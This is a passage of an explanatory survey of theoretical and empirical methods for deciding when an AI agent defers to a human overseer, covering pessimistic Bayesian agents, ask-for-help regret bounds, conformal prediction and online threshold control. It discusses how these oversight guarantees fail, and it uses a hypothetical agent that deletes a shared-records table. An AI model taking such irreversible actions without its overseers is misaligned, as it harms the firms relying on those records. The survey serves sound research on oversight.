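Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dealt with incomplete lists by allowing an infinite one, which can include every computable model of the world. Their agent can defer to an overseer, whom they call the mentor. It works as follows:

1. The agent gives each model a starting probability and updates it as evidence arrives.
2. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a set value *β*, such as 99%.
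3. It judges each plan by the expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the best worst case.
4. It estimates what the mentor would achieve, using one model of the world and one of the mentor, both drawn at random according to its beliefs. It defers if this estimate beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

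Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let *E* be such an event. Consider a model that matches the real world exactly until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and let *w* be its starting probability. The probability that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time without the mentor is at most

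(1 − *β*)/*w*.

Until *E* happens, the gloomy model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no evidence can favor the true model over it. If *β* is high enough, the gloomy model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes *E* has a worst case of zero. The agent then either does something else or defers.

Designers do not have to describe *E* in advance. It could be the deletion of one particular table, so the result can cover the shared records even if no file mentions the other firm, as long as nobody has deleted that table before. But an agent this pessimistic would be similarly wary of deleting any other table for the first time. The agent must also be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a *β* of 99.999999%.

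Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can compute this agent's beliefs in general. Their results about performance and deferral hold only in the limit, so they do not bound how many questions the agent asks along the way.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for guarantees that do not require beliefs about every possible world. At each step *t*, their agent sees a situation *x*<sub>t</sub> and either takes an action *y*<sub>t</sub> or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff *μ*<sub>t</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>t</sub>) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs,

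*μ*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) × *μ*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>) × … × *μ*<sub>T</sub>(*x*<sub>T</sub>, *y*<sub>T</sub>),

which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

Most learning theory adds payoffs up instead, which can hide risk. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has an excellent average but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the run minus the agent's chance.

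To apply an answer to a new situation, the agent needs some connection between the two. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization:

|*μ*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μ*<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *π*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Here *π*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between situations *x* and *x*′, and *L* is a constant. If the agent in *x* copies what the mentor did in *x*′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most *L* times that distance.

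Even with this assumption, the paper's first theorem shows that an agent generally has to keep asking at a steady rate to avoid near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it would almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the possible situations into many narrow sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one gives no information about any other section. Because the sections are narrow, local generalization keeps the risk from each mistake small, but the risks accumulate. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 100 questions. It asks in at most 1% of the sections, so it picks the wrong action about half the time. Each wrong action carries an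 average risk of only 0.0025%, but the agent takes about half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

### Situations on a line

A simpler example shows why spacing out the questions does not solve the problem. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the agent asks whenever no earlier question lies within 0.01. The questions are more than 0.01 apart, so about 100 cover the whole interval. If *L* is 2, copying the answer to a question 0.01 away can carry a 2% risk. Over 1,000 steps at that risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.98<sup>1000</sup>, or about 2 in a billion.

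To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, the agent would have to ask at nearly every step. The risk per step has to be about 0.001%, so the agent can act without asking only if it has already asked about a situation within 0.000005 of the current one. Random situations are almost never that close together.

Most situations also take more than one number to describe. With ten numbers, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 100<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> points, far more than anyone could ask about.

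### How a known set of policies helps

The 2% risk in this example applies only when the agent's action differs from the mentor's. If the mentor is always safe and the agent differs on three of the 1,000 steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or 94%. The agent therefore needs a way to predict the mentor's choices.

The second theorem of Plaut, Zhu and Russell assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. Rules of the form "delete if older than some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. If the VC dimension is finite and situations do not cluster too tightly, an agent can ask for help on a share of steps that approaches zero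 as runs get longer, while its regret also approaches zero. If the set meets a stricter measure of simplicity, the theorem also covers situations that an adversary chooses freely.

To limit the number of mistakes, the algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually follows a policy drawn according to the weights. It also requests the mentor's help whenever the proposed action is not one the mentor chose in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits how harmful each mistake can be.

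Plaut, Zhu and Russell give exact bounds for rules with a few cut-offs on a line, and these bounds hold whatever order the situations come in. The agent divides the line into small intervals, asks once in each, and splits an interval in half after using it many times. Suppose there is a single cut-off, with one right action below it and another above it. For *L* = 2 and a million steps, one setting of the algorithm then adds at most 0.9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and asks at most 150,000 questions, so an overseer might have to answer on up to 15% of the steps.

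### When mistakes change what comes next

Those results compare the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, but a bad action can lead to situations that the mentor would never have faced. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must earn rewards in a world where some changes are permanent. In its example, an agent has two unlabeled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent cannot know which to try.

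In this version, the agent and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately, so an agent that gets stuck in the bad state falls further behind at every step. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can keep both its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions growing more slowly than the number of steps. The key step in the proof shows that if a method adds at most *R* to the total risk over *T* steps, for any risks that satisfy local generalization, then its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (*T* + 1) × *R*. Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation lead to similar probabilities for the next situation.

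The improvement over asking at every step is small when situations are complex. The bound on the number of questions grows as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions. For ten dimensions and a million steps, the bound is about 534,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the need to ask.

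### Conformal prediction

Another approach, conformal prediction, uses a calibration set, which is a collection of past cases with known answers. It doesn't need a set of policies or a measure of distance. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023 for robots that plan with language models, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. It builds a set of possible user intentions and asks unless the set contains exactly one (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*).

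For an agent choosing which table to delete, the standard method would work like this:

1. For each of *n* past cases, engineers compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. They choose an error rate *ε* and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.
3. In a new case, the agent keeps every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
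4. If exactly one option remains, the agent acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the agent keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. If it gives tables A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, A and B remain, so it asks for help. If it gives them 90%, 8% and 2%, only A remains, so it deletes A without asking.

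The right option is in the set with probability at least 1 − *ε*, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. This guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The agent acts wrongly without asking only if the right option is missing from the set, which happens at most 10% of the time.

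The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it is weak when cases that need a person are rare. At an error rate of 1%, it allows 10,000 errors in a million actions. If only 100 of those actions need a person, the agent could miss all 100 and still satisfy the guarantee.

It also fails for new kinds of case, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose the company collected its past cases before it started sharing records with the other firm. The agent may give 98% to the usual deletion and act, although the right option is now to leave the records alone. If calibration cases follow a distribution *P* and new cases follow *Q*, the guaranteed probability falls to

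1 − *ε* − TV(*P*, *Q*),

where TV is again the total variation distance. Nobody can measure this distance for a change that nobody has seen yet. Successive steps of one task are not exchangeable either, since each depends on what the agent did before.

### Controlling misses during use

Kiyani and colleagues avoid the need for exchangeability by adjusting the threshold for asking while the agent works. They limit the missed-support error, which is the share of cases where help would have improved the agent's output but the agent acted alone, out of all cases where help would have improved it. This equals 1 minus recall. They prove that the agent stays within the limit with the fewest requests if it asks whenever the probability that help would improve its output is above a threshold.

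The agent finds out whether help makes a difference only when it gets help. Under this method, the agent therefore always asks when the score is above the threshold, and asks with a small probability *m* when the score is below it. The threshold drops if help makes a difference after one of these random questions, and rises slightly if help makes a difference after a question asked above the threshold. The random questions give even a completely unfamiliar case some chance of reaching the overseer.

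The resulting guarantee holds for any sequence of cases. With probability 1 − *δ*, the share of misses is at most the chosen target plus a margin that shrinks with *N*, the number of cases where help would have mattered. The main part of the margin is

√(8 ln(4/*δ*)/(*mN*)).

If *m* is 10% and *δ* is 5%, the margin is 59 percentage points when *N* is 1,000 and 6 points when *N* is 100,000. If help matters in only 100 of a million actions, the margin is above 100 points, so the guarantee rules nothing out, even though the agent would send about 100,000 random questions. The method can also correct its threshold only after some errors have been observed, so it is unsuitable when a single error is catastrophic.

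In practice the method did better than this bound suggests. Kiyani and colleagues tested it with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans and mathematics. They set the target to each model's share of misses when it decided for itself whether to ask for help. When the score was learned from a numerical representation of the prompt, the method matched that target with fewer requests than the model made on its own, in all 12 combinations of task and model. Using the model's plain confidence as the score was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests than the model made on its own.

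The help in these tests included extra test results, database queries and hints from a stronger model, and the researchers mostly had correct answers they could use to check whether the help mattered. A company may instead have to judge this by whether the overseer changed the agent's plan. If its overseers approve everything, the method will record that help never matters and learn to ask less.

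### Similar situations that call for different actions

Local generalization is the premise that conflicts most directly with the failures described earlier. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that represented size as a single number might violate the premise. They reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know this encoding, but it must know how far the current situation is from earlier ones.

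That reply preserves the theorem but doesn't solve the practical problem. The distance must be large whenever the right action changes sharply, and a system that could measure such distances would already have solved most of the problem of detecting novelty. Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm in effect needs a perfect out-of-distribution detector. In CoinRun, for example, the agent's internal features apparently did not reflect the one change that mattered.

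If nothing the agent can see mentions the other firm, the shared records are at distance zero from ordinary test records. Local generalization would then imply that deleting them as usual is exactly as safe as the mentor's choice, which is false. The theory doesn't cover this case because it applies only when the agent observes everything relevant about its situation.

The premise cannot simply be dropped, because Plaut, Zhu and Russell also proved that if a single departure from the mentor's policy can be fatal, no agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps can reliably avoid catastrophe, even when the set of policies has finite VC dimension.

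### Mentors who do not follow one known policy

The theorems also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation, and that the mentor's policy is in a set known to the agent. Real overseers work in shifts, disagree with each other and change their minds. They may also approve more readily as requests pile up. Cohen and Hutter cover some of this by allowing the mentor's choices to be random and to depend on everything that has happened so far, but their result applies only to an agent that nobody can run.

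The set of policies is also hard to choose, because a small set may leave out the policy the overseer actually follows, while one large enough to include every consideration a person might raise, such as contracts with other firms, takes many more questions to learn. Both the regret and the number of questions in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's bounds grow with the set's VC dimension. No one has shown that a human overseer's judgment belongs to a set small enough for these bounds to be useful.

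### Overseers without a good answer

Plaut and his coauthors measure the agent's performance against its mentor's. If the mentor is only 99.9% safe at each step, an agent that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret but will still probably cause a catastrophe within 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to use the system at all.

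The mentor in these proofs chooses the action, whereas the overseer of a coding agent often has to judge an action the agent proposes, which can be harder. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the sequence is so complex that the mentor would never take it by accident. For example, a database administrator might approve a 300-line script that corrupts the backups, though they would never write one. Having the overseer choose the action avoids this risk but limits the agent to actions the overseer can think of.

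Some overseers also don't know enough to judge a case. Suppose an agent asks a sales manager whether it may lower the isolation level of a live database. This setting controls how much programs running at the same time can read of each other's changes. The manager has no basis for an answer, so their approval doesn't make the change safer.

Such a request can still be useful if the agent asks about consequences instead. The manager may not understand isolation levels but can decide whether it is acceptable for a few customers to be charged twice. This does not help if the agent has misunderstood the situation and describes the consequences incorrectly. The manager can also forward the request to someone who knows more, or to the people the decision would affect.

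An overseer who can answer "I can't tell" also gives the agent a reason to choose a reversible action. Suppose deleting a table has a 5% chance of being a mistake that would cost $10,000, so blind approval has an expected cost of $500. For $20, the agent could instead rename the table and keep it for a month, which gives anyone who still needs the records time to complain. The agent could do this without asking and save the overseer's time, but asking lets a person know that nobody has settled the question.

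Agents that choose their own questions can make the overseer's job harder. The online essay *Reliable prediction* warns that a learner that picks the most ambiguous questions may ask "weird" ones that teach it little. One remedy it mentions is to ask only questions drawn from a realistic model of the questions that come up. This keeps the questions closer to what people can answer, but may also filter out the unusual cases where the agent most needs help.

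None of this works if waiting is dangerous and no action is reversible, as might happen during surgery. When every plan has a worst-case value of zero, Cohen and Hutter's agent hands control to the mentor, who has to act even if they don't know what to do.
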